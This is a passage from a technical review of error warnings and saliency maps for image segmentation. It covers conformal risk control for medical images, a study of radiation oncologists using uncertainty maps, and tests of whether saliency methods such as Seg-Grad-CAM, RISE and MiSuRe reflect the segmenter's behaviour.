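| 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 49 | 9 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 24.8 | 0.194 |
| 322 | 63.6 | 0.198 |

The added 1 stands for the new image, whose errors nobody knows yet. If we knew them, we could choose the smallest warned area at which the average missed-error fraction over all $n+1$ images was at most $\delta$. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the $n+1$, so its expected missed-error fraction would be that average. The actual rule replaces the new image's unknown fraction with 1, the worst possible value, which makes the warned area at least as large. Extra warnings can't increase the missed-error fraction, so its expected value is still at most $\delta$.

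This guarantee holds on average. If one repeatedly drew a calibration set and a new image containing errors, both from the same source, the mean missed-error fraction of the new images would be at most $\delta$. A particular calibration set may give a threshold that is slightly too high, and the warnings may miss every error in a single image.

Paul and colleagues checked this by reshuffling their calibration and test images 500 times. With a target of 0.20 for non-boundary errors, the mean missed-error fraction was 0.194 on ISIC and 0.193 on BUSI, the breast ultrasound set. The test-set average still exceeded the target in 41% of the shuffles on ISIC and 43% on BUSI. Without the added 1, the means were 0.201 on ISIC and 0.214 on BUSI. Adding 1 mattered more on BUSI because that set had only 49 calibration images with non-boundary errors, compared with 128 on ISIC.

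A stricter version of the method limits the share of images that exceed the target. Paul and colleagues set this limit at 5%, separately for images with boundary errors and images with non-boundary errors. An image exceeded the target if more than a fifth of its errors of that type fell outside the warnings. The stricter version roughly doubled the warned area, to 23.7% on ISIC and 38.6% on BUSI.

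The guarantee holds even for a poor error map, but a poor map needs warnings on more of the image to reach the same target. On ISIC, Paul and colleagues' best error predictor needed warnings on 11.4% of the image to meet a target of 0.20 for both boundary and non-boundary errors, while a predictor that uses only a small window around each pixel needed them on 17.8%. The warned area at a fixed target is therefore another useful way to compare error maps.

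The target also greatly affects workload. On ISIC, the regional warnings covered 7.3% of the image with a target of 0.30, 11.4% with 0.20 and 18.9% with 0.10. On BUSI, they covered 13.1%, 20.0% and 30.9%. Paul and colleagues describe 0.20 as a research setting, not a clinical tolerance.

### Separate thresholds near and far from the contour

A warning threshold can meet a target set for all errors together and still leave a whole lesion without a warning. Suppose an image has 90 wrong pixels along the predicted contour and 10 in a missed lesion elsewhere. If the warnings cover all 90 contour pixels and none of the 10 lesion pixels, the missed-error fraction is 0.10, well below a target of 0.20.

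RACE-Triage, the warning system that Paul and colleagues built, avoids this by applying conformal risk control twice, setting one threshold within five pixels of the predicted contour and another everywhere else. Each has a target of 0.20. The researchers compared this regional policy with a pooled policy, which has one threshold for the whole image. Both policies used the same masks and predicted error map.

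A third policy controlled for the amount of warning. In each test image, it placed warnings on the same number of pixels as the regional policy did, but chose the pixels with the highest predicted error. It can't be used in practice without first running the regional policy to get that number.

| Images and policy | All errors missed | Boundary errors missed | Non-boundary errors missed | Warned area |
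|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, pooled | 18.1% | 13.7% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
| ISIC, regional | 19.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| ISIC, highest-ranked, matched area | 15.2% | 11.2% | 28.4% | 11.4% |
| BUSI, pooled | 17.9% | 11.8% | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| BUSI, regional | 18.8% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| BUSI, highest-ranked, matched area | 13.5% | 7.8% | 26.2% | 20.0% |

The pooled policy met its overall target on both datasets but missed about a third of the non-boundary errors. The regional policy reduced the share missed to about a fifth. On ISIC, it did this by raising the threshold near the contour from 0.215 to 0.260 and lowering it elsewhere to 0.120. A pixel far from the contour therefore gets a warning at less than half the predicted error required near it.

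On BUSI, the regional policy slightly exceeded the target for non-boundary errors, at 20.9%, but only 52 test images had such errors, so the excess is well within the range expected by chance. The ultrasound guarantee also rests on an assumption that nobody can check, because images of one patient aren't independent and the collection, which has 780 images from 600 patients, doesn't identify which images share a patient.

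In the matched-area control, the plain ranking warned about as many pixels in each image as the regional policy did, but still missed 28.4% and 26.2% of non-boundary errors because it put many of the extra warnings near the contour. The regional policy's improvement therefore doesn't come merely from warning about more pixels. However, the plain ranking missed fewer errors overall, so it would be the better choice if every wrong pixel mattered equally.

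The regional policy also found hardly any more wrong pixels in total than the pooled one. On ISIC, warned pixels that were actually wrong made up 2.5% of the image under both policies. On BUSI, they made up 4.2% under the pooled policy and 4.3% under the regional one. The extra warned area was therefore almost entirely correct pixels. However, the regional warnings caught more errors from missed or invented regions and fewer from slightly misplaced edges. The share of missed-lesion components that the warnings touched rose from 0.722 to 0.818 on ISIC and from 0.611 to 0.763 on BUSI. For someone counting lesions or looking for missed ones, this improvement is probably worth the extra checking.

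Simpler ways of shifting warnings away from the contour helped less. Paul and colleagues added a constant tuned on development images to the predicted error of every pixel far from the contour, then applied a pooled threshold. This missed 23.8% of non-boundary errors on ISIC and 27.1% on BUSI, with slightly smaller warned areas than the regional policy. Giving each region a fixed quota of warnings missed 23.6% on ISIC and 26.8% on BUSI, with the same average warned area as the regional policy.

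Some images need much more review than the average warned area suggests. Under the regional policy, one ISIC image in 20 had at least 23.5% of its area warned, and one BUSI image in 20 had at least 38.5%. The warnings were also more scattered, with an average of 4.7 separate regions per ISIC image compared with 3.4 under the pooled policy. Merging nearby regions preserves the guarantee, because extra warnings can't increase the missed-error fraction. Widening every warned region by two pixels reduced the average to 2.9 regions per image but increased the warned area to 15.3%.

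Another approach is to make each image's warned area a fixed multiple of the number of errors that the map predicts in each region. On ISIC this reduced the average warned area from 11.4% to 10.6% with almost no change in missed errors. On BUSI it slightly increased both. The error predictor underestimates the number of errors in images where the segmentation model confidently missed a lesion, so the multiplier had to be large enough to cover those images, which made the warned area too large in the rest.

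Dividing errors by their distance from the contour gives no guarantee for other groups. On BUSI, the regional policy missed 22.4% of non-boundary errors in images of malignant lesions and 19.3% in images of benign ones. These groups are small (21 and 27 images), so the difference may be due to chance. But a clinic that needs the same protection for malignant lesions can't ensure it by calibrating on a mixture of patients.

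### Images from another hospital

The guarantee no longer applies if new images come from a different source. Paul and colleagues tested this by applying their ISIC networks and thresholds unchanged to the 200 skin photographs of PH². The regional policy missed 21.4% of boundary errors and 26.2% of non-boundary errors, both above the 20% target. The lesions in PH² are larger and the segmenter often drew their outlines too tightly, which produced more distant errors.

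Recalibrating on local images corrected the average miss rates. Paul and colleagues made 100 random splits of PH², each with 100 calibration and 100 test images, and reset only the two thresholds for each split. The regional policy then missed an average of 19.1% of boundary errors and 19.3% of non-boundary errors, while the warned area rose from 13.9% to 16.2%. A recalibrated pooled threshold still missed 34.9% of non-boundary errors, so separate thresholds were needed even with local data.

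The number of images with the relevant errors matters more than the total number of images. Typically, 59 of the 100 calibration photographs had a non-boundary error. A hospital whose segmenter makes such errors in one image in ten would need several hundred labelled images to get 59 with an error of this kind.

Flagging a fixed share of each image's pixels offers no guarantee, and the warnings can become nearly useless while the reviewer's workload stays the same. In Maganti's test with mild noise and blur, flagging the most uncertain pixels, as measured by dropout, reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels by only 7.9%, compared with 45.6% on clean photographs. If the policy flagged a quarter of each image, those pixels contained about 31% of the errors, compared with an expected 25% for a random quarter. Maganti recommends monitoring the AUROC on a small labelled sample and flagging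 whole images instead of pixels once it falls below about 0.70.

### A conformal pipeline that accepts or rejects street-scene labels

*Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, 2024) uses the same family of methods to produce masks in which a pixel can have several candidate labels, with a limit on the expected loss. RACE-Triage does not change the labels and instead limits the share of errors that fall outside the warnings.

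Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, instead aim to limit the error rate among the labels a system accepts. They recorded street scenes in Lisbon with cameras on bicycles and labelled them as path, obstacle or background, mostly with automatic tools. They tested the segmenters DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer.

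They fine-tuned each segmenter to output an amount of evidence for each class. Formulas convert these amounts into the mean entropy and the mutual information, so one run of the segmenter is enough. For each predicted class, they chose the highest uncertainty threshold that kept the error rate among accepted calibration pixels at or below the target. The system accepts a label only if the mean entropy and the mutual information are both below their thresholds for that class. Otherwise, it marks the pixel as uncertain.

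This target does little to protect against missed objects. In the strip with 88 more pixels of easy background, the mask labels 96 pixels as background, and three of these are wrong, an error rate of 3.1%. If the calibration images were like this, a target of 5% would allow the system to accept every background label, although two of the three wrong pixels make up a whole missed object. The missed-error fraction among pixels labelled as background would be 1.

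The statistical guarantee is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, for several reasons:

- The selection formula uses the plain error rate on the calibration pixels, without the added 1. (The paper's settings mention a finite-sample correction for SegFormer only.)
- Rejecting more pixels can increase the error rate among those that remain, if most of the rejected ones were correct. Conformal risk control requires a loss that can't rise as one becomes more cautious.
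- Badjie and colleagues calibrate on individual pixels, but neighbouring pixels in a video frame tend to be right or wrong together. Millions of pixels may therefore amount to far fewer independent examples.

With a target error rate of 1%, the reported rate was 0.5% for path pixels accepted from DINOv2, 37% for its accepted obstacle pixels, and 98% for SegFormer's accepted path pixels. The 98% can't be right if it describes the same labels as the paper's precision scores. About 93% of the pixels that SegFormer labelled as path were correct before the system rejected any, so accepting 99% of them can't leave 98% wrong. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the method controls errors, and they don't show it meeting its target for every class.

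Badjie and colleagues attribute SegFormer's high path risk to errors that its uncertainty scores don't capture. They also found that uncertainty separated correct from incorrect pixels less well on COCO, a public collection of photographs. They recommend checking risk for each class and recalibrating for each new setting.

### What oncologists did with an uncertainty map

All these results measure the errors inside the warned area, but they don't measure whether a person would notice and correct them. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, gave uncertainty maps to four radiation oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience in outlining organs. Each oncologist corrected the outlines of the prostate and rectum in the same 35 MRI scans twice, first without a map and then, at least four weeks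 later, with one.

The outlines came from ten nnU-Nets. The uncertainty at each voxel was the standard deviation of their ten probabilities. It was shown on a colour scale from blue (low) to red (high), which the oncologists could blend with the scan in their usual planning software.

Three of the four oncologists were faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7.0 to 6.0 and from 6.0 to 4.0. The fourth estimated the time instead of measuring it, and gave seven minutes per patient with and without the map. Three oncologists said the map was helpful, and one mentioned finding regions of interest faster.

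With the map, the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels than before in prostate areas of low uncertainty. This was the largest change, and it was unexpected, because Rogowski and colleagues had thought the oncologists would concentrate on areas of high uncertainty. The final prostate outlines were also closer to the network's original ones. The number of edits to the rectum showed no clear change.

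The map may not have caused these changes. The session with the map always came second, so the oncologists may have worked faster because they had seen the scans before, or edited less because they were tired of the task. The rectum results are some evidence against a general loss of effort, which would probably have reduced edits there too. But the study didn't measure how much an oncologist's corrections vary between sessions without a map.

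The map made one oncologist more confident in the final outlines of both organs and another less confident in both. The oncologist whose confidence fell was also the one who did not find the map helpful, although Rogowski and colleagues considered this person the most influenced by it.

More importantly, the study doesn't show whether the corrected outlines were better, because Rogowski and colleagues compared them with the network's outlines and with each other, not with an independent reference. Fewer edits in low-uncertainty areas could mean that the oncologists stopped making unnecessary changes, or that they stopped correcting real errors.

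In one case, an oncologist changed the prostate outline considerably without the map (a Dice score of 0.91 against the network's outline) but left it nearly unchanged with the map (0.98). In another, an oncologist added a highly uncertain region to the rectum that they had left out the first time. The map may have influenced both decisions, but without a reference there is no way to know whether it improved either.

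The network's masks were also very good, with median Dice scores of 0.97–0.99 between the original outlines and those corrected without a map. A study with so few large errors provides little evidence about whether a map helps someone notice a missed lesion.

### How to display the warnings

Research on display preferences doesn't settle that question either. Rogowski and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, by Huet-Dastarac and colleagues, radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a binary display, which marks each voxel as certain or uncertain, to a continuous colour scale. In the other, by De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues, oncologists preferred a rainbow colour scale for maps of tumour probability and liked these maps better than single contours.

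The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a tumour probability map helps someone draw an outline, while an uncertainty map helps them decide where to check one. A binary display suits checking, and a warning threshold produces one. But people can prefer a display that doesn't help them find more errors.

### Errors outside the warned area

The main risk with either display is that reviewers rely on it too much. They may treat unmarked parts of the image as safe, but those parts can still contain errors the model made with high confidence. One of the oncologists in the prostate study was concerned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

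Suppose a reviewer working without a map finds 75% of the non-boundary errors in a typical ISIC image that has any. With the map, the same reviewer checks only the warned area but corrects every error there. They would then find 68% of the errors under the pooled policy and 81% under the regional policy. So if warnings replace a check of the whole image, a reviewer can find fewer errors with them than without them, even after catching every error in the warned area.

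A safer procedure would be to look over the whole image for missed or invented objects first, then switch on the warnings to check details. This would save less time, and none of these studies tested it.

Testing whether reviewers over-rely on the warnings would require scans with reference masks and enough serious errors, including some outside the warned area. Each reviewer would correct some scans with warnings and others without, in random order, seeing each scan only once. The main measure would be the share of errors corrected, calculated separately inside and outside the warned area. If reviewers corrected a smaller share of the errors outside it when the warnings were on, that would be direct evidence of over-reliance.

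## Making a saliency map for a segmentation and testing whether it reflects the model

Warnings show a reviewer where to look, but finding out what in the image led the segmenter to its labels requires a saliency map. Most saliency methods come from work on classifiers, which give a whole image one score per class. A segmenter gives every pixel one score per class, so a segmenter with 20 classes produces four million scores for a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels. Whoever makes the saliency map has to choose which of these scores it should explain.

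### Choosing the output to explain

The usual choice is a class $c$ and a region $M$, which may be all the pixels that received that class, a single object or even one pixel. Adding up the scores in the region gives a single number, as in a classifier:

$$S = \sum_{i \in M} y_i^c,$$

where $y_i^c$ is the raw score of class $c$ at pixel $i$, before the softmax. Dividing $S$ by the number of pixels in $M$ gives an average instead. This only rescales the map, so it matters only when maps for a large and a small region share one colour scale.

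Adding up probabilities instead of raw scores makes a bigger difference. With two classes, a small change in a pixel's raw score changes its probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. The mask on the 12-pixel strip covers pixels 4–7, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. If all four raw scores rise by the same small amount, 59% of the rise in summed probability comes from pixel 7, the false positive, and only 7% from pixel 5. A map for the summed probabilities would therefore mostly explain the least certain pixel in the mask, whereas summing raw scores gives all four pixels equal weight.

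If $M$ comes from the mask, it also leaves out everything the segmenter missed. To explain a missed object, one has to draw the region by hand and choose a class that the segmenter didn't assign there.

### Weighting feature maps by their gradients

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps. These are grids, often much coarser than the image, that record where the network detected certain patterns. The gradient of $S$ with respect to a value in one of these grids is the rate at which $S$ changes when that value changes slightly.

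Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers, uses these gradients to decide how much each feature map matters. Vinogradova and colleagues extended it to segmentation in 2020 under the name Seg-Grad-CAM. If the chosen layer has feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ with $N$ positions each, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_u}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

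The weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient averaged over feature map $k$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the positions that count in favour of the class. Enlarging $L$ to the size of the image gives the saliency map.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, point out that this averaging throws away the positions of the gradients. A region in the bottom right corner probably owes little to the top left corner, but Seg-Grad-CAM gives a feature map the same weight in both places. Their own method multiplies each feature map by its gradients position by position:

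$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{Up}\Big[\text{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big] \odot A^k\Big).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication of matching positions. Pool takes the mean or maximum of the gradients in small windows, and Up restores the original grid size. A window of one position leaves the gradients unchanged. Averaging over the whole grid gives Seg-Grad-CAM.

To see the difference, suppose a toy layer has a single feature map with four positions, and the class score at each position is the feature map's value there. The score at position 4 then depends only on the value at position 4.

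| Map for the score at position 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, window of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, window of 2, mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, window of 2, maximum | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Seg-Grad-CAM gives position 1 as much credit as position 4, although changing position 1 can't affect the score. If the region included both positions 1 and 4, every value in the Seg-Grad-CAM map would double, but the map would keep the same shape. With many feature maps, a different region can change how much weight the method gives each one, but not the relative credit of positions within it. Larger windows in Seg-XRes-CAM bring back a milder form of the same problem, as position 3 shows.

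The evidence from real networks is weaker than the argument. Hasany and colleagues compared the two methods by eye on a few photographs and abdominal CT scans, using two convolutional segmenters and one transformer-based segmenter. Seg-XRes-CAM's maps were closer to the regions they were supposed to explain.

They also tried keeping only the part of the image that the map highlighted and running the segmenter again. Taking the maximum in each window usually kept more of the image than taking the mean, and it reproduced the original labels better. With the mean, the highlighted part was sometimes too small for the segmenter to find the object.

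Both methods also require choosing a layer. *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) explains why this choice is harder to justify in segmentation than in classification. Most people use the bottleneck, the narrowest layer, because it summarises the image. But other layers also affect the output. In a U-Net, for example, shortcut connections carry fine detail around the bottleneck, and a map from the bottleneck can't show what that detail contributed. The last layer before the output determines the labels but doesn't summarise the image.

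The bottleneck also limits the map's resolution. If a network shrinks a 256-pixel-wide image to a grid 16 positions wide, each value in the map covers 16 by 16 pixels. Smoothing the enlarged map makes it look more precise than it is.

### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion methods don't need a layer, because they hide part of the image and run the segmenter again. RISE, another method that began with classifiers, does this many times with random stencils. A stencil $m_k$ multiplies the image pixel by pixel, so it leaves some areas visible and darkens others. The saliency map is a weighted sum of the stencils,

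$$L = \sum_k d_k\, m_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the Dice overlap, within the chosen region, between the segmenter's labels for the altered image and its labels for the original. A pixel gets a high value if the labels in the region tend to survive when that pixel is visible. No reference mask is involved, so the method explains wrong labels in the same way as right ones.

Dice is a coarse measure for small regions. If $M$ is a single pixel and the segmentation uses hard labels (0 or 1), $d_k$ is 1 when the pixel keeps its label and 0 when it doesn't. A fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.55 then doesn't change the map.

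MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", looks for a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the labels. It has two stages:

1. Black out everything except the predicted object and run the segmenter. If the Dice overlap with the original prediction is 0.9 or less, enlarge the visible area slightly and try again. The first area to exceed 0.9 is the sufficient region.
2. Within that region, adjust the stencil $m$ to make it as small as possible while preserving the prediction.

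The second stage minimises a sum of three terms. Leaving out some weights, it is

$$\lambda\,\overline{m} + \gamma\,\text{TV}(m) + (1 - \text{Dice}).$$

The first term is the stencil's average value, which penalises a large visible area. The second, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and so keeps the stencil smooth. The third penalises any departure from the original prediction.

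Hoyer and colleagues' grid saliency uses a similar optimisation but never hides the object, so it can only show which surroundings mattered. MiSuRe can also show that part of the object was unnecessary. On Hoyer and colleagues' photograph of a cow labelled as a horse, MiSuRe would presumably have to enlarge the visible area until it included enough of the scene to restore the label "horse".

The four methods differ greatly in cost:

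| Method | Resolution | Computation | Effect of the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | grid of the chosen layer | one forward and one backward pass | changes the mix of feature maps |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | grid of the chosen layer, coarser with larger windows | one forward and one backward pass | changes the weight of each position too |
| RISE | coarse, set by the stencils | 2,000 forward passes in the Seg-XRes-CAM experiments | changes the weight of each stencil |
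| MiSuRe | close to single pixels after stage 2 | one forward pass per enlargement, then repeated forward and backward passes | sets the starting area |

Explaining several regions with RISE takes less computation than it might seem, because each run labels every pixel and the same 2,000 outputs can be reused for any region and class in that image. Using far fewer stencils is a poor way to save time because it tends to produce spurious patterns.

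### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, which uses no network but produces outlines that closely resemble some saliency maps. The paper proposes two tests, both for image classifiers.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computes the map again after each step. This gradually erases everything the network learned, so a map that depends on it should change. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

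Plain gradients with respect to the input pixels and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes gradients almost as usual but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. In a network trained on shuffled labels, it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

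Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the original, then multiplies by the difference between the two. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in both maps, but the signs of the values had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were taken into account. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the image. On a black background the product is zero whatever the network does, so the digit or bird always stands out.

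The test is fairly easy to pass. In the toy layer above, reversing the sign of the link between feature map and score changes Seg-Grad-CAM's map from (1, 0, 0.5, 1) to all zeros. The map therefore depends on the weights, but at least half of the credit in the original map goes to positions that have no influence on the score.

### Whether a failed test condemns the method

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. If an image contains only one centred object, a good map of the trained network highlights that object. A random network may also respond to the object because nothing else is there. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were perfect.

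They designed tasks to separate these cases. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while a second learned to identify the shape. A third task placed two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in every task, as its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those for random networks.

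This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but it doesn't remove all doubt about the method. On the ordinary tasks, plain gradients changed and guided backpropagation didn't, although the layout of the images was the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more modestly that the test may be too weak to rank methods and that comparisons should be specific to a task.

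The network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three detectors, which draw boxes around objects. They applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image, and scored the changes by eye on 15 images. Higher scores meant greater sensitivity to the weights:

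| Detector | Guided backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They concluded that the detector matters more than the saliency method. The first two rows fit this, but the method made a large difference on Faster R-CNN. The top score for guided backpropagation is also less informative than it seems, because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units. Without them, guided backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and works much like plain gradients.

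The Faster R-CNN maps also revealed a problem with automatic scoring. After randomisation, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern. The pattern's centre had moved, but a standard measure of image similarity still gave the old and new maps a fairly high similarity score because the pattern itself persisted.

Even an untrained convolutional segmenter computes each pixel's score mainly from the part of the image around that pixel. Its gradient map for a region $M$ will therefore tend to be brightest near $M$, just as a trained segmenter's will. This weakens the visual evidence for Seg-XRes-CAM, because we would expect an untrained network's map to stay close to the chosen region too.

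A randomisation test on a segmenter is more informative if $M$ stays fixed at the region from the trained segmenter, since the randomised one will produce a different mask. It also helps to compare the maps separately inside $M$ and at various distances from it, so that their shared brightness around the region doesn't count as similarity.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A deletion test checks the map against the segmenter's behaviour on a particular image. The test deletes the highest-ranked pixels, for example by blackening them, then runs the segmenter again and measures how far $S$ falls. If the map is faithful, $S$ should fall further than it would if the same number of other pixels were deleted.

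*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes two problems with testing saliency maps by deleting parts of photographs. Blacked-out areas may make an image unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the score even if the missing content didn't matter. The shape of the deleted area can also leak information. Deleting exactly the pixels of a bus leaves a bus-shaped hole, from which a network might still recognise the bus.

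The second problem affects MiSuRe directly. Its first stage cuts the predicted object out along its outline and puts it on a black background, which practically gives the segmenter the outline it is supposed to find. If the overlap exceeds 0.9 straight away, either the object's texture or its silhouette may have been sufficient. Filling the silhouette with plain grey would help to tell which. If the segmenter still finds the object, the sufficient region shows little about how the segmenter uses the image content inside it.

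To avoid such leaks, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* divides every image into the same kind of non-overlapping patches and deletes one at a time. It then computes the Spearman correlation between each patch's total saliency and the fall in the class score when that patch is deleted. Training the network on images with missing patches would make such images familiar to it, but the network being tested would then differ slightly from the one to be explained.

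Deleting one patch at a time can miss contributions that overlap. Suppose a segmenter labels a region "bus" whenever either the wheels or the windows are visible. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the label, so both seem irrelevant. RISE would show that they matter. If each part is visible in half of the stencils, independently of the other, the region is always labeled "bus" when the wheels are visible but only half the time when they are hidden. Both results are correct, because deletion measures the effect of hiding a part while the rest of the image is visible, whereas RISE averages over images in which other parts are hidden too.

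### A benchmark on segmenters

A benchmark from March 2026 applies deletion tests to three pretrained segmenters, DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, on two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC and SBD. It compares pooled gradients, element-wise gradients, region occlusion (which hides the cells of a fixed grid) and a combination that gives most weight to areas where gradients and occlusion agree. The main quantities are:

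- **Target deletion drop**: how far the score of the chosen region falls after deletion of the most salient pixels. Higher is better.
- **Off-target drop**: how much the same deletion changes scores elsewhere, whether up or down. Lower is better.
- **Leakage**: how much of the map's saliency lies outside the target region.
- **Insertion gain**: how far the target's score rises when one starts with a blank image and adds the most salient pixels.
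- **Stability**: how little the map changes after a slight change to the image.

Region occlusion had the largest target deletion drop. Element-wise gradients scored 0.223 on SBD and 0.287 on Pascal VOC, and region occlusion scored at least 1.8 times as high on both. But occlusion had an advantage because it builds its map by hiding parts of the image and measuring the fall in the score, which is nearly the same procedure as the test.

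Insertion reversed the order. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the insertion gain over 11 runs on SBD and six on Pascal VOC:

| Map | SBD | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Element-wise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Region occlusion | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| Combination | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

Broad maps do well on insertion because they restore more of the scene at once, which a segmenter may need before it recognises anything. The map that scored best on deletion therefore scored worst on insertion, so calling a map "faithful" means little without naming the test. The benchmark includes no significance tests, and some of the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means.

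Element-wise gradients were the fastest to compute and the most stable, scoring 0.978 on both collections. But stability isn't evidence of faithfulness, because an edge detector would probably be stable too, even though it doesn't depend on the segmenter.

The off-target results again depend heavily on the network. On Pascal VOC, element-wise gradients had an average off-target drop of 0.982, which looks very poor, but nearly all of it came from DeepLabV3, in both of its runs. The drop was about 2.565 for DeepLabV3, 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP.

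The leakage score is harder to defend as a measure of faithfulness. It penalizes saliency outside the target, but the segmenter in the cow example did depend on the surroundings. A faithful map of that error would have high leakage, and a map confined to the animal would score better but leave out the cause. Low leakage is a reasonable goal only if we already know that the context didn't matter.

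In the benchmark's failure cases, the maps cover thin structures and weak boundaries incompletely, and they assign textured surroundings saliency that may be unwarranted. A fixed grid contributes to the incomplete coverage because a cell wide enough to hide a lamp post also hides what is next to it.

### Checking a single map

These results don't justify trusting a saliency map for a new segmenter without checking it. Seg-Grad-CAM is a poor choice for explaining part of a mask, because its formula doesn't take into account where that part is. Element-wise gradients can suggest what mattered using little compute, and occlusion can then test that suggestion on the same image.

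Suppose a map highlights a patch of road beside an object. One can cover the patch with a plain square, record the fall in $S$, and repeat this with 20 squares of the same size placed at random. These should be at a similar distance from the object, because nearby content usually has more influence. The check takes 22 runs of the segmenter, including one on the original image. If the highlighted patch were no more important than the others, it would produce the largest of the 21 falls only about one time in 21.

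## Whether a saliency map can show where the mask is wrong

Covering a highlighted patch can show that the patch mattered to the segmenter's output, but not whether that output is right. Randomisation and deletion tests compare the saliency map with the model, never with the reference mask. They therefore don't justify what people often do, which is to suspect an error where the map is bright away from the object and to trust the mask when the map is bright on the object.

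### A perfectly faithful map of the strip

Suppose the segmenter for the 12-pixel strip uses each pixel's input value as its logit, the raw foreground score. Pixel 5 has a foreground probability of 0.97, so its input value is ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48. To explain the mask, we add up the logits of pixels 4–7. The gradient of this sum is 1 at those four pixels and 0 at the other eight. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its input value gives a saliency map whose values add up exactly to the sum, so the map is perfectly faithful.

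| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 3.48 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, if each logit averages three pixels | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saliency is zero at three of the four errors (pixels 3, 10 and 11). At the fourth, pixel 7, it is lower than at any other pixel in the mask. The map therefore ranks pixel 7 above five correct pixels and below three. Each of the other errors ties with five correct pixels and ranks below three. Counting each tie as half, the map orders 5 + 3 × 2.5 = 12.5 of the 32 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.39. This is worse than chance, while entropy has an AUROC of 0.72.

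Reversing the map, so that low saliency marks a likely error, raises its AUROC to 0.61, which is still below that of entropy. The result improves if we explain all 12 labels instead of only the mask, using the background score wherever the segmenter chose background. Each pixel's saliency is then the distance of its logit from zero. The two edge errors have the lowest values, and the reversed map ranks the pixels exactly as entropy does. In this model, saliency can therefore be used to find errors, but only because it reproduces the segmenter's confidence.

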